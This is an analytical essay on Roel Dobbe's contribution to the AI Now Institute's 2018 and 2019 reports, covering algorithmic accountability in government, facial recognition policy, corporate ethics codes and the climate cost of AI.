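# Roel Dobbe and the AI Now Institute reports of 2018 and 2019

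## Dobbe's role at AI Now and what can be attributed to Dobbe

Roel Dobbe is a control engineer and assistant professor at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, where he studies how software changes public services and infrastructure. From 2018 to 2020 he was a postdoctoral researcher at the AI Now Institute, a centre at New York University that studied the social consequences of artificial intelligence. AI Now published an annual report on the state of the field, and Dobbe co-signed the editions of December 2018 and December 2019. Both were collective works that advised governments and companies on how to hold those who build and use AI accountable for its effects.

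An *automated decision system* is software that makes decisions about people or helps officials make them, such as how many hours of home care a disabled person receives or whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. Such a system can be as simple as a fixed scoring formula on an assessor's laptop. Even that counts as "AI" in *AI Now Report 2018*, where Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018) used the term for everything from early rule-based programs to deep neural networks.

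A *sociotechnical system* consists of technology, people and institutions, and its behaviour arises from their interaction. In the home-care example, it would include the software, the nurse who enters the answers, the agency that sets the budget and the office that hears appeals. A bad outcome may start with any of these or with how they interact, so someone who tests only the software can miss it.

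### From control engineering to New York

Dobbe trained at Delft in control engineering, the discipline of measuring what a machine or network is doing and adjusting it so that it stays within set limits. According to TU Delft, he took a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering in 2007 and a master's in systems and control in 2010, with thesis research at the University of California, Berkeley. He then left engineering for a while. He worked at the Nationale DenkTank, a Dutch think tank, on trust and citizen participation in public institutions, then joined the consultancy A.T. Kearney in Amsterdam, where his clients were utilities, healthcare organisations and financial firms.

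He returned to Berkeley for a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer sciences from 2013 to 2018, advised by the control theorist Claire Tomlin and co-advised by Duncan Callaway of the university's Energy and Resources Group. His research combined optimisation, machine learning and control theory to monitor and steer safety-critical systems. MyData's *Roel Dobbe*, a speaker biography from his AI Now years, lists power systems and the diagnosis and treatment of cancer as applications. In 2017 he also worked with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory on local electricity grids, including state estimation, which means working out the condition of a whole network from incomplete measurements.

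In 2016, Dobbe worked as a data scientist at C3 IoT, a Silicon Valley company that sold machine-learning products to energy firms. There he built tools that made models easier to interpret and diagnose, and helped launch a platform that let customers do machine learning without writing code. The company is relevant to the question of authorship because the 2019 report criticizes it.

While still at Berkeley, Dobbe founded a student organisation called Graduates for Engaged and Extended Scholarship in and around Engineering. It aimed to bring engineers into contact with other disciplines and with the social effects of what they built. He founded it before he had any post at AI Now, which suggests that his interest in the subject did not start there.

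### The institute and its founders' employers

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded and led AI Now. Whittaker and colleagues called it the first university research centre devoted specifically to AI's social significance, and listed four research areas. Three covered bias, people's rights and the automation of work. The fourth, "safety and critical infrastructure", clearly fits Dobbe's earlier work on power grids. But Whittaker and colleagues did not name the researchers in any of the four areas, so it is only a reasonable guess that Dobbe worked in that one.

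CPDP's *Roel Dobbe*, a later biography for a conference on privacy and data protection, describes him as "an inaugural postdoc" of the institute. He was therefore among its first postdocs, but the institute had already issued annual reports in 2016 and 2017, and the 2018 report continues some of their positions. In 2016, AI Now recommended that two American laws, on computer fraud and digital copyright, should not restrict research into the auditing of AI. The 2018 report said it was going further, and asked companies to waive trade secrecy for software sold to government. The 2017 report had already called for strong oversight to accompany ethical codes. Any assessment of Dobbe's influence on the 2018 recommendations has to exclude what the institute was recommending before he joined.

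In 2018 AI Now also joined the American Civil Liberties Union and more than 30 other organisations in calling on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to government agencies. It ran expert workshops and a public symposium for which over 1,000 people registered. The MacArthur Foundation names itself as a supporter of the work in *AI Report Recommends Stronger Ethical Safeguards*. The annual reports are part of this mix of research and advocacy, which is relevant when weighing their claims.

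The founders also had other employers. The title page of the 2018 report lists "Google Open Research" beside Whittaker's name and "Microsoft Research" beside Crawford's. The passages on Google show little sign that these jobs softened the report. The authors criticised Google at length for its drone-surveillance work for the Pentagon and its plans for a censored search engine in China. They also raised what they called "serious questions" about a plan to read students' emotions in a university classroom with a system based on Microsoft's tools.

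Whittaker's interest is easier to see. In November 2018, a month before the report was published, some 20,000 Google workers walked out in protest at the company's handling of harassment, discrimination and pay. Whittaker was one of the eight core organisers, as the report's endnotes disclose. The organisers had demanded an employee representative on Google's board and an end to inequity in pay and opportunity, and the report recommends both to technology companies in general. This does not make them bad recommendations, but Whittaker's organising is a more likely source for them than Dobbe's engineering.

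### Two collective reports

The 2018 report has ten authors and makes ten recommendations. It runs to 62 pages, 19 of them endnotes. It surveys a year of journalism, court cases and scholarship, and its authors ran no experiments. They concentrated on the United States, where the institute had its expertise and where several of the largest AI companies are based.

Their central theme was the "accountability gap" between those who develop and profit from AI and those most likely to suffer when it fails. Under the recommendations, governments would give sector regulators more powers, restrict facial recognition and apply truth-in-advertising law to AI products. Companies would accept outside audits, waive trade secrecy in the public sector, protect employees who object to a project and deal with discrimination in their own workplaces. The recommendations also included a full account of what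 each AI system is made from, more money for litigation and organising, and university AI programmes that reach beyond computer science. AI Now Institute's *Let's begin with better regulation, protecting workers* (2018), the post that launched the report, reprinted all ten recommendations in full, which indicates that the institute regarded them as the main product.

A year later, *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019) made 12 recommendations. It had 16 authors, nine of whom had also written the previous report. Of that report's ten authors, only Oscar Schwartz did not return. The emphasis had moved towards organised resistance by tenants, who opposed facial recognition in their housing, and by students, who protested against technology companies' contracts with military and border agencies. The report examined these coalitions and their tactics, and addressed its advice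 to policymakers, advocates and researchers.

The 2018 report's title page lists ten authors and, separately, two research assistants, Alex Campolo and Gretchen Krueger. The report does not credit any chapter, section or recommendation to an individual. The institute's citation for the 2019 report lists 16 names but not their individual contributions.

The order of the names doesn't show what Dobbe contributed either. In 2018 the two founders come first and the other eight follow alphabetically, which puts Dobbe third. The 2019 list is close to alphabetical throughout, and Dobbe is second because only Crawford precedes him alphabetically. On its web page, the institute now asks readers to cite the 2018 report as Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues (2018), *AI Now 2018 Report*, which moves Dobbe from third place to second. This citation has 11 names instead of ten because it adds Amba Kak, who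 is not on the original title page. In the web citations for both reports, Kak follows Elizabeth Kaziunas, out of alphabetical order, so somebody may have adapted the 2018 citation from the 2019 one.

### Three grades of evidence

The evidence for Dobbe's own contribution depends on the kind of text. It falls into three grades, which support different claims.

*Joint text* makes up almost all of both reports. Dobbe signed it, so it is fair to hold him to it as a public position. For example, he and nine co-authors recommended that regulators of particular sectors oversee AI. Any of the ten may have proposed this, so it would be unfair to write that Dobbe did. Signing a report with ten recommendations also does not show that he cared about all of them equally.

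*Cited text* is a passage in which the authors rely on Dobbe's own research. A clear example is in the 2018 report's chapter on fairness, where the authors introduce a broader approach to bias with the words "Dobbe et al." and cite a paper he wrote that year with Sarah Dean, Thomas Gilbert and Nitin Kohli. The idea demonstrably came from work he co-wrote, but the paper has four authors, and a citation does not identify who added it. Dobbe may have written the paragraph himself, or a colleague may have read the paper and thought it useful.

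The 2019 report contains *reused text* from an article on AI and climate change that Dobbe had published earlier that year with one coauthor, Whittaker. In one of the reused sentences, they wrote that C3 IoT had started out to help the transition to renewable energy and now helped large oil and gas companies speed up extraction. Dobbe had worked at C3 IoT three years earlier, on products for energy customers, and he is the only one of the two known to have first-hand experience of the company. He is therefore probably the source of the example, though Whittaker also signed the article and both thanked their AI Now colleagues for input.

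Sometimes a later statement strengthens the case for attributing a view to Dobbe, whoever first drafted it. The article described a dominant belief in the AI field that "bigger is better", and the 2019 report makes the same argument. In November 2020 Dobbe repeated the argument to the magazine *Geographical*, without co-authors, and called the belief false, according to TU Delft's *Roel Dobbe in Geographical about the carbon footprint of AI* (2020).

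The same method also traces some ideas to people other than Dobbe. AI Now Report 2018 called for an account of the "full stack supply chain", meaning everything an AI system depends on, from data and models to energy, minerals and human labour. The idea was developed from an essay and map by Crawford and Vladan Joler, which traced the resources behind a single Amazon Echo speaker. The word "sociotechnical" occurs in the same discussion, so its presence in the report is not evidence of a contribution by Dobbe, even though the word became prominent in his later work. Another of the institute's main proposals, the algorithmic impact assessment, is a review of what an automated system will do to people, carried out with public participation before and during the system's use. It came from a separate AI Now publication that the endnotes credit to Reisman and colleagues.

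In one of these cases, Dobbe took up a colleague's concept, the full stack supply chain, and was using it under his own name within about a year. By 2019 he and Whittaker were asking climate policymakers to account for that supply chain, and they used Crawford and Joler's map to illustrate it.

This evidence establishes only the minimum that Dobbe contributed. He may have drafted whole chapters that cite none of his papers and reuse none of his sentences, which would be ordinary in a group of ten.

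### Dobbe's own account

Dobbe has spoken about the period only briefly. Three years into his post at Delft, he told the Dutch-language technology magazine Computable that "we" had taken a broader view of AI's social impact since 2015, first with doctoral students at Berkeley and then at the AI Now Institute. He said he had helped build the institute.

The remark is useful mainly for its date, which puts his broader view about three years before the move to New York. The student organisation at Berkeley fits that chronology. So does his comment in TU Delft's *A safe and just algorithm start with a systems perspective* that the work still feels like pioneering after ten years. Whenever he said it, ten years earlier was before 2018. In the same piece he called it a good thing that he had left the United States for Delft, and described its Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management as the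 logical place for him. The MyData biography, which dates from his time at AI Now, traces his interest in whose values enter the design of algorithms back to his mixed background in research, consulting and industry.

Dobbe was one of AI Now's first postdocs, so his claim to have helped build it is plausible if "build" means early staffing and research. Crawford and Whittaker had already founded the institute and published two annual reports by the time he arrived. His claim about 2015 calls for more caution, because people often trace their firm beliefs back to an early start, and he made the claim in a single sentence roughly eight years later. His publications from 2018 onwards are better evidence of what he already thought when he joined.

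## Accountability for government algorithms and tests on the public

The home-care software on an assessor's laptop was a real system in Arkansas, and it is the clearest case of the accountability gap in the 2018 report. Whittaker and colleagues described how this gap arises inside government, and most of their remedies address a particular point where somebody could have prevented or corrected the harm.

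### How an agency loses control of its decisions

The trouble usually starts when agencies under pressure to cut costs look for software that will let them do more with fewer resources. They often judge the software by how much money it saves. They buy it from a private vendor and use it without proper testing. Case workers who once had discretion now pass on results that they can neither explain nor change. Someone who wants to appeal may find that the vendor treats the formula as a trade secret, which also prevents auditors from examining it. Because each person sees only their own result, it is hard for any of them to recognise a fault that affects hundreds of people.

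Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, signed up for an Arkansas disability programme in 2008. A nurse assessed her needs, and the state gave her 56 hours of home care a week. In 2016 an assessor used proprietary software on a laptop, and the state cut her hours by 43%, to 32. It did not explain the result or let her discuss it. According to Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, hundreds of other disabled people also lost many of their hours. Legal Aid sued and eventually won a ruling that the new system was erroneous and unconstitutional, but the cuts had already done much of their harm.

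Whittaker and colleagues argued that a flawed formula is worse than a biased nurse, since the state applies the formula to everyone. That is right, but a formula is also easier to challenge, because one ruling can help everyone the formula affected, while no single lawsuit could correct the judgement of every nurse in Arkansas. The case is weaker evidence about the state's motive. Whittaker and colleagues described national austerity but did not show that Arkansas adopted this program to save money.

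In Houston, secrecy was the main problem. The school district bought a system that rated teachers by their students' test scores, and used the ratings to decide whom to promote or dismiss. The district had all the data, yet none of its employees could explain or reproduce a rating. When the teachers' union sued, the vendor fought to keep the system's workings secret. The judge ruled that using the system could violate the constitutional right to due process, especially where trade secrecy kept teachers from understanding decisions about them. The district then settled and agreed to abandon the system, so the court never issued a final judgment on the constitutional question.

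Los Angeles County adopted its child-welfare software in 2013 without reviewing it first. The county ordered a review only after the death of a child whom the software had failed to flag.

### Tests on the public

Companies also test unfinished systems on people who have not agreed to take part. The education company Pearson inserted psychological messages into its learning software to see how 9,000 students would respond, and did not tell the students, their parents or their teachers.

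The gravest example in the 2018 report is from March of that year, when a self-driving Uber failed to detect a woman in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, and hit and killed her. Uber had disabled the car's automatic emergency braking, leaving a human minder as the last safeguard. The minder was distracted and took the blame. According to the report, Uber suffered no serious consequences.

Whittaker and colleagues attributed the death to both the safety driver's distraction and the disabled brakes, and objected that only one of the responsible parties faced consequences. Arizona also played a part, because it had let companies test self-driving cars since 2015 without settling who would be liable for a crash. The account dates from nine months after the death and relies on press coverage.

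### Regulators, contracts and lawsuits

To address the lack of testing, the authors proposed giving existing regulators more power to audit and monitor AI, each in its own field. They opposed a national AI safety body and a general system of AI certification. They argued that health, education, welfare and criminal justice each have their own laws and hazards, which a general body would not know well enough. A welfare regulator, for instance, would know how losing 24 hours of care a week affects a disabled person.

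The AI Now Report 2018 offered the US Federal Aviation Administration and National Highway Traffic Safety Administration as models. The second is an awkward choice because it oversees road vehicles, the field in which the Uber death happened. A specialist regulator needs adequate powers and the will to use them, but the recommendation deals only with powers.

The authors wanted vendors to waive any trade-secret claim that prevents a full audit of software sold to government. Public buyers would demand the waiver before signing, when they have the most leverage. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) wrote that the contract should at least open up all information about testing, validation and unequal effects on different groups. They thought a vendor was unlikely to have a legitimate commercial secret in the mere existence of a system or the purpose for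 which an agency bought it. The AI Now Institute (2019) added, in comments to New York City officials, that there is often no evidence that inspection harms a vendor's competitive position.

A waiver would have helped the Houston teachers' experts, but the district would have needed more, because its staff could not reproduce the ratings even with the data. Agencies also need people who can understand what a vendor shows them.

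The AI Now Report 2018 also asked for more funding for litigation, labour organising and community participation, because the people most at risk are often the least able to contest a decision. Arkansas is good evidence for this, since the disabled residents had a case but needed Legal Aid to bring it. But lawsuits come late and depend on somebody noticing the harm.

### Algorithmic impact assessments

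The algorithmic impact assessment was meant to catch problems before an agency commits itself. Reisman and colleagues modelled it on the environmental impact statements that American federal agencies have to prepare. It works as follows:

1. The agency publishes its definition of an automated decision system, even if it believes it has none.
2. It discloses each system that it uses or plans to acquire, with the system's purpose, reach and timetable.
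3. It assesses each system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and explains how it will deal with them.
4. It sets out how outside researchers will get access once the system is running.
5. The public comments on all of this before the agency makes its final decision.
6. People who think the assessment inadequate can take their objection to an oversight body, or to court if the agency will not put things right.
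7. The agency renews the assessment on a regular schedule, for example every two years.

The process applies however an agency gets its software. The data company Palantir had given its platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council than a purchase would have been. Reisman and colleagues also insisted that the "system" under review include more than code. A reviewer assessing a tool that scores defendants, for example, has to know how police officers and judges influence its inputs and interpret its scores.

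Whittaker and colleagues wrote that affected communities should be able to "potentially reject" a system, but it is less clear who would make that decision. In the procedure above, residents can object, but an oversight body or a judge decides. Reisman and colleagues cited Santa Clara County in California, where elected supervisors must approve new surveillance technology. Neither arrangement gives the community a veto or settles who speaks for it when its members disagree.

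Boston used an algorithm to plan new school start times, partly because students of colour mostly attended schools with inconvenient hours. The plan would have given parents with children in both middle and high school two very different timetables, and civil rights groups objected that many poorer parents had jobs without flexible hours. The city dropped the plan after a public backlash. Whittaker and colleagues reasonably concluded that consulting these parents earlier would have saved time and money. But dropping the plan also left the students it was supposed to help with the old start times, so even when people have a right to reject a system, it still needs to be compared with what it would replace.

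In 2019 Crawford and colleagues asked that the assessments also cover climate, health and geographical displacement. The assessments would then consider people the software makes no decisions about, such as residents displaced by a technology-led development. The broader scope suits large projects better than small ones. A formula that sets home-care hours on a laptop uses very little energy, and an agency that must report on the formula's climate effects has less time to check whether the hours are right.

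### Facial and affect recognition

The AI Now Report 2018 called for "stringent regulation" of facial recognition and of affect recognition, which claims to read emotions or character from faces, voices or movement. It proposed that national laws set limits and require oversight, and that communities be able to refuse the technology in public and private settings. The AI Now 2019 Report went further, calling for a moratorium on facial recognition in sensitive social and political settings until researchers had studied the risks and adequate rules existed, and for a ban on affect recognition in important decisions.

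The change was smaller than these headline demands suggest, because the body of the 2018 report already stated that policymakers should not fund or extend the use of either technology in public spaces.

The two demands differ because the objections differ. Facial recognition can identify people, and the concerns are its errors, its unequal accuracy and the power it gives to whoever runs it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Berkeley researchers had used Amazon's software to compare photos of members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos, and got 28 false matches. Whittaker and colleagues reported this as an error rate of nearly 40% for non-white members. That cannot be right, because Congress had more than 100 non-white members, and 40% of them would be more than 28. The ACLU found that nearly 40% of the *false matches* were people of colour, who made up about a fifth of Congress,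 so the disparity was real but much smaller than reported.

The AI Now Institute doubted that affect recognition had anything valid to measure. Much of the software rests on the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that a few basic emotions show on the face in the same way everywhere. Lisa Feldman Barrett and other psychologists have rejected that theory and found that context and culture matter much more. Better training data would not fix this, so pausing use of the software to improve it would make little sense. According to AI Now Institute's *Researchers criticize AI software that predicts emotions*, the institute made the ban its top priority partly because there was still time to prevent widespread adoption.

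AI Now Institute's *The Growing Pushback Against Harmful AI* (2019) reports that companies and governments increased their use of facial recognition that year, including in public housing. Tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn were fighting their landlord's plan to install it at the entrance.

### New York City's task force

New York City, where AI Now is based, made an early attempt to put these ideas into law. In August 2017 the council member James Vacca introduced a bill that would have made city agencies publish the source code of their algorithms. City officials objected that this was impractical and a security risk. A later draft required only a public list of systems and their purposes. The final version, which became law in January 2018, dropped the disclosure requirement and created a task force to make recommendations.

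Richardson (2019), *Confronting Black Boxes*, gives the critics' account of what followed. Rashida Richardson, who co-signed both annual reports, edited this "shadow report" for a coalition of advocates and researchers, and Dobbe contributed to it. Whittaker sat on the task force. At a council hearing in April 2019, almost a year after the mayor appointed the members, the chairs admitted that the task force had not agreed on what an automated decision system was and had not examined any that the city used. Members from outside government had repeatedly asked to see some.

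The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) gave a more favourable account, citing more than a dozen formal meetings, briefings from agencies and over 400 recommendations to consider. But it confirmed that members never agreed on a definition of an automated decision system. The law's definition was so broad that it arguably covered spreadsheets and internet searches. Reisman and colleagues had foreseen this problem, using the example of a spell-checker, and proposed letting each agency write its own definition and defend it in public.

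The task force proposed a central office to guide agencies and rank systems by priority. Agencies would hear from affected communities where this was "legally permissible and operationally feasible", which leaves the choice to the agency. The report was not binding. The mayor responded by creating the post of algorithms officer, which Richardson dismissed as an effort to "seem like they did something", according to Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019).

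The next mayor's administration cut the post in 2022 and moved its duties to a new technology office, according to City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025). The council eventually secured some disclosure. Agencies must now report every year on the algorithmic tools they have used, including each tool's purpose, data and vendor, according to ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation. This is close to the list the council gave up in 2017, except that agencies report on tools after they have begun using them.

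In November 2025 the council voted 48–0 for a bill to create an office of algorithmic accountability. According to the summary in New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), the office would assess the risks of tools before agencies deploy them, take complaints and carry out corrective action. That is much closer to an algorithmic impact assessment, although the summary mentions no right for residents to reject a tool. Progress elsewhere in the city government was slow. McDonough's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city had only partially implemented recommendations from 2023 on its use of AI.

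New York never tried the full procedure that AI Now had proposed, so its experience cannot show whether the procedure works. The task force spent months discussing systems in the abstract because the city would not say which ones it had, and this shows how much depends on the first disclosure.

### Canada, the European Union and the case for general rules

Canada went further and made assessments compulsory for federal agencies. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, officials answer a questionnaire that places a system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels require more safeguards, such as expert review and human involvement. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* describes this as a "checklist-style" version of the idea. Agencies publish the results, and people can contest individual decisions, but the public has no formal power to stop a system. Data &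 Society's *Assembling Accountability* lists public consultation and redress among ten components to consider in every impact assessment. Canada provides redress more clearly than consultation. Reisman and colleagues had warned that without oversight an assessment could become a formality for agencies.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers all sectors in one law, whereas AI Now preferred regulation by sector. The duties it imposes depend on how risky a use is. Its high-risk category includes systems that help decide who gets public benefits, a job or a school place, and would probably have covered the software in both Arkansas and Houston. Public bodies have to assess the effects of many such systems on fundamental rights before using them. The Act bans AI that infers emotions at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and treats most other emotion recognition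 as high-risk. It comes closer than any other major law to meeting the 2019 demand, but still allows the police or an insurer to use the technology under conditions.

There is a good case for general rules of this kind. Vendors sell similar products to many agencies. The company behind the Los Angeles child-welfare software also developed a system for Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where the researcher Virginia Eubanks found similar problems. A general regulator could pass on what it learned from the first failure. General-purpose AI models, which are built for many uses, strengthen the argument because a flaw in one model can affect hospitals, schools and courts at once, and no sector regulator oversees the model itself. Sector regulation also leaves gaps wherever lawmakers have not acted. Enacted AI laws in the United States are still few and narrow, and states and cities are working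 out their own approaches without a comprehensive national law, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026).

Whittaker and colleagues would reply that harm depends on where and how people use a system. They doubted that one certification standard could be reliable in every context, and pointed to similar concerns about privacy certification. A model may pass a general test and still be a bad way to allocate home care. This is a strong argument against relying on general rules alone, but not against having them. Their other proposals also went beyond single sectors, including national laws on facial recognition for public and private users and trade-secrecy waivers from every vendor to government. The AI Act partly combines the two approaches by leaving some of its enforcement to existing regulators in fields such as finance and medical devices.

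It is too early to say how well the European approach protects people like the Arkansas residents. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

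## Company power and the climate cost of AI

Trade-secret waivers and impact assessments apply where a government buys or uses software. Much of what AI companies do involves no public agency, and in 2018 they usually responded to criticism by publishing a code of ethics. Whittaker and colleagues argued that such codes did little to close the accountability gap, and used Google as their main example.

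### Google's principles and Dragonfly

In March 2018 journalists revealed that Google was building AI for Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-surveillance programme. Employees protested, and in June Google said it would leave the project when its contract ran out. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published seven principles for AI and a list of uses that Google would not pursue, including weapons and any technology that contravenes "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Google did not make clear who would oversee the principles.

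Later that year, journalists revealed that Google was developing Dragonfly, a censored version of its search engine for the Chinese market. Human rights organisations said this violated human rights law, and therefore Google's own principles. More than 700 employees publicly joined Amnesty International's call to cancel it. Pichai defended the project as "exploratory". By December Google had neither cancelled it nor explained how it fitted the principles, and nobody outside the company could force it to do either. Whittaker and colleagues cited Lucy Suchman, a scholar of human-computer interaction, who called such principles "vacuous" without bodies for deliberation, appeal and redress.

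Dragonfly is good evidence that an ethics code does not by itself stop a project, but weaker evidence that codes are useless. Whittaker and colleagues accepted that people can later judge a company by its code, and Dragonfly's critics did judge Google by its code. In July 2019 a Google executive told a US Senate committee that the company had ended the project. But a company can also rewrite its code, and in February 2025 Google removed its list of uses it would not pursue, which had included weapons.

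There was still little research on codes of ethics in 2018. In one experiment, telling engineers to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, had no observed effect on their decisions compared with a control group. Reminders of real scandals, such as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, seemed more likely to make engineers reflect.

Whittaker and colleagues also worried that ethics codes could delay binding law, because a company that publishes one appears to have dealt with the problem. They argued that most codes leave ethical judgement to a narrow circle of experts, who discuss how to build a system better but not whether to build it.

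### Boards, auditors and workers

The 2018 recommendations would supplement ethics codes by giving workers and independent experts some influence over a company's decisions. Ordinary employees would have a representative on the board of directors, and independent experts would audit important systems and publish their findings. Workers would also have the right to know what they were building, to refuse work on ethical grounds without retaliation, and to report wrongdoing in the public interest.

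The right to know matters most for engineers, because they cannot object to a project whose purpose the company hides from them. Whistleblowers inside technology companies gave journalists much of the information that set off the protests of 2018. Engineers also had bargaining power, since they were hard to replace. A week after its employees walked out, Google stopped forcing sexual harassment claims into private arbitration, and Facebook, Square, eBay and Airbnb soon did the same.

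This success also shows the limits of worker pressure. Google gave up forced arbitration but did not agree to put an employee on its board. Other directors could outvote a single employee member, especially at companies such as Google and Facebook, whose founders control most of the shareholder votes. Contract workers outnumbered Google's direct employees by 2018 and had much less power to refuse a task. Employees may also want things that the public does not, such as keeping a profitable but harmful product.

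Outside advice is also a weak check on a company that picks its own advisers. The 2018 report's recommendations included external ethics boards. Google appointed one in March 2019 but dissolved it just over a week later, after employees objected to one of its members.

Whittaker soon became a test case for the proposed protections. In April 2019 she told colleagues that Google had said she would have to give up her work at AI Now to stay at the company. Google denied retaliating against her, and she left in July. In 2025 California passed a law that protects some employees of leading AI companies who report catastrophic risks, but it would probably not help an engineer who objected to a censored search engine.

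The 2018 report recommended that technology companies provide protections for their workers, but in 2019 Crawford and colleagues said that technology workers should have a right to know what they build and to contest harmful uses of it. They extended the argument to people managed by AI, such as warehouse workers whose employer uses software to set their pace, and recommended that unions help them contest this use of AI.

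Unequal power connects these cases with the Brooklyn tenants who opposed facial recognition at their front door. An employer or landlord can impose a system on people who cannot easily leave, and then learn more about them through it. Making the software more accurate would not change that. According to Digital Watch's *AI Now Institute publishes 2019 report*, a main finding was that community groups, workers, journalists and researchers, rather than corporate ethics statements, had done most to press companies and governments to set limits. Dragonfly fits that finding. But several of the authors had taken part in the campaigns they were assessing, and they gathered examples of pressure without measuring how often it worked.

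### The full stack supply chain

Whittaker and colleagues called for an account of the full stack supply chain, including the test data, the interfaces between programs and the undersea cables, so that outside auditors would know what they were auditing. They described this as "a necessary condition for a more responsible form of auditing".

Crawford and Joler's map of the Amazon Echo shows how far such a chain can reach. Asking the speaker for a song depends on lithium from Bolivia, data labelled by workers in southeast Asia, container shipping and distant data centres. The discarded device may end up on a rubbish heap in Ghana, Pakistan or China. An auditor who examines only the software would see none of this. The labelling work is often badly paid. The International Labour Organization surveyed 3,500 people doing such online tasks in 75 countries and found that a substantial number earned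 less than their local minimum wage.

The word "necessary" is too strong for some audits. An auditor checking the Arkansas home-care formula needs to know where its data and rules came from, but not who mined the metal in the assessor's laptop. Information about minerals and energy is needed to work out the total burden of AI and who bears it. The argument is strong for that purpose, because one company's figures often depend on another's. In 2019 Dobbe and Whittaker gave the example of Amazon Web Services, which by their account had close to half of the cloud computing market. Because Amazon disclosed so little about its energy use, the millions of organisations that relied on it could not work out their own emissions.

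### Dobbe and Whittaker on climate

On 20 September 2019, workers from 12 technology companies joined a global climate strike. They demanded that their employers reach zero carbon emissions by 2030 and end all contracts with fossil fuel companies. Dobbe and Whittaker opened their article on AI and climate change with this strike. According to the AI Now Institute, the article appeared on 17 October, two months before the annual report.

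Dobbe and Whittaker began with an estimate by Lotfi Belkhir and Ahmed Elmeligi that the whole technology sector would produce 3.0–3.6% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions by 2020, about as much as aviation. Data centres would account for 45% of the sector's emissions and networks for 24%. If data traffic and storage kept growing exponentially, the sector's share of global emissions could reach 14% by 2040.

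They then argued that AI was making the problem worse. OpenAI had reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every three and a half months since 2012. They blamed the belief that "bigger is better", which they called "inherently flawed", and quoted Rich Sutton, an AI researcher at DeepMind, as someone who held it. Sutton had claimed that methods which exploit more computation are the most effective in the end. The article gives no evidence against this, and the much greater abilities of later, larger models support Sutton. Its better argument is that accuracy is not all that matters, and that researchers should report a model's computing costs beside its accuracy. Dobbe returned to the subject of scale and energy in 2025.

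Technology companies were also selling AI to the oil industry. Amazon promoted a programme called "Predicting the Next Oil Field in Seconds with Machine Learning", and Microsoft held an event on AI for oil and gas. C3 IoT, Dobbe's former employer, had oil and gas clients that included Royal Dutch Shell, Baker Hughes and Engie, according to the article. Engie is a weak example, because the French utility sold its exploration and production business in 2018. Dobbe and Whittaker did not estimate how much extra oil or gas AI had helped to produce. A later joint statement published by EPIC, an American privacy organisation, raised the same objection and put the extra carbon emissions in the millions of tonnes.

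Dobbe and Whittaker made seven recommendations to policymakers:

1. Require companies to publish their full energy use and carbon emissions, in a form that lets customers see the impact of their own computing.
2. Account for the full stack supply chain, including mining, labour and waste.
3. Judge progress by total emissions and not by efficiency alone.
4. Calculate the climate effects of AI in policies that are not about energy, such as farming or transport.
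5. Bring technology regulation and climate policy together, starting with the new European Commission.
6. Restrict the use of AI to speed up fossil fuel extraction.
7. Stop companies from developing and using technology to track and exclude vulnerable people, including climate refugees.

The third recommendation rests on the *rebound effect*, in which people tend to use more of something when it becomes more efficient, cancelling part or all of the saving. Their example was a study of ride-sharing that simulated travel decisions in Paris. Cheaper and easier shared rides led to more car use, which wiped out 68–77% of the expected cut in carbon dioxide and 52–73% of the wider social benefits, such as cleaner air and less congestion. The study is a good reason to count total emissions, but it does not show that efficiency is futile, since roughly a quarter to a third of the carbon saving remained.

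### From the article to the annual report

In the climate section of the 2019 report, Crawford and colleagues reused the article's complaint about the industry's secrecy, in places almost word for word, as well as its passages on scale and C3 IoT. Their fifth recommendation, that governments should make the AI industry disclose its climate impact, is close to the article's first. They compared this disclosure with rules for cars and airlines, and added that companies should report emissions separately from any offsets they buy. Their request that impact assessments cover climate resembles the article's fourth recommendation. But the article's boldest proposal, to restrict AI for oil extraction, is not among the report's 12 recommendations.

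This is the clearest sign of Dobbe's work in either annual report. The subject also matches his earlier research, including an August 2019 paper on using machine learning to run electricity grids, which he wrote with Berkeley researchers and which the AI Now Institute lists among its climate publications. Still, Whittaker co-wrote the article, and others at the institute worked on climate. Theodora Dryer, who also signed the 2019 report, was the institute's lead research scholar for climate and water by early 2021, according to Greens/EFA's *A Digital and Green Transition* (2021), the programme of an event at the European Parliament.

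### Testing the numbers

The article's most striking figure was that training a single language model had produced 300,000 kg of carbon dioxide, as much as 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. Emma Strubell and colleagues had estimated this figure for a *neural architecture search*, in which a computer tries out thousands of possible designs for a model, rather than for ordinary training. They put the training of BERT, a widely used language model, at about 650 kg.

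Strubell and colleagues' estimate was far too high even for the search. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, put the emissions at about 3,200 kg, lower by a factor of 88. They could check how the search was done because Google had run it. Google had used more efficient chips and data centres than Strubell and colleagues had assumed, and had tested the designs on a smaller task.

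Google had an interest in a low number, but its explanation is specific and convincing. The mistake also supports the demand for disclosure, because outsiders had to guess at facts Google already had. Training runs soon grew large enough for their emissions to exceed the old figure. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, produced about 550,000 kg of emissions.

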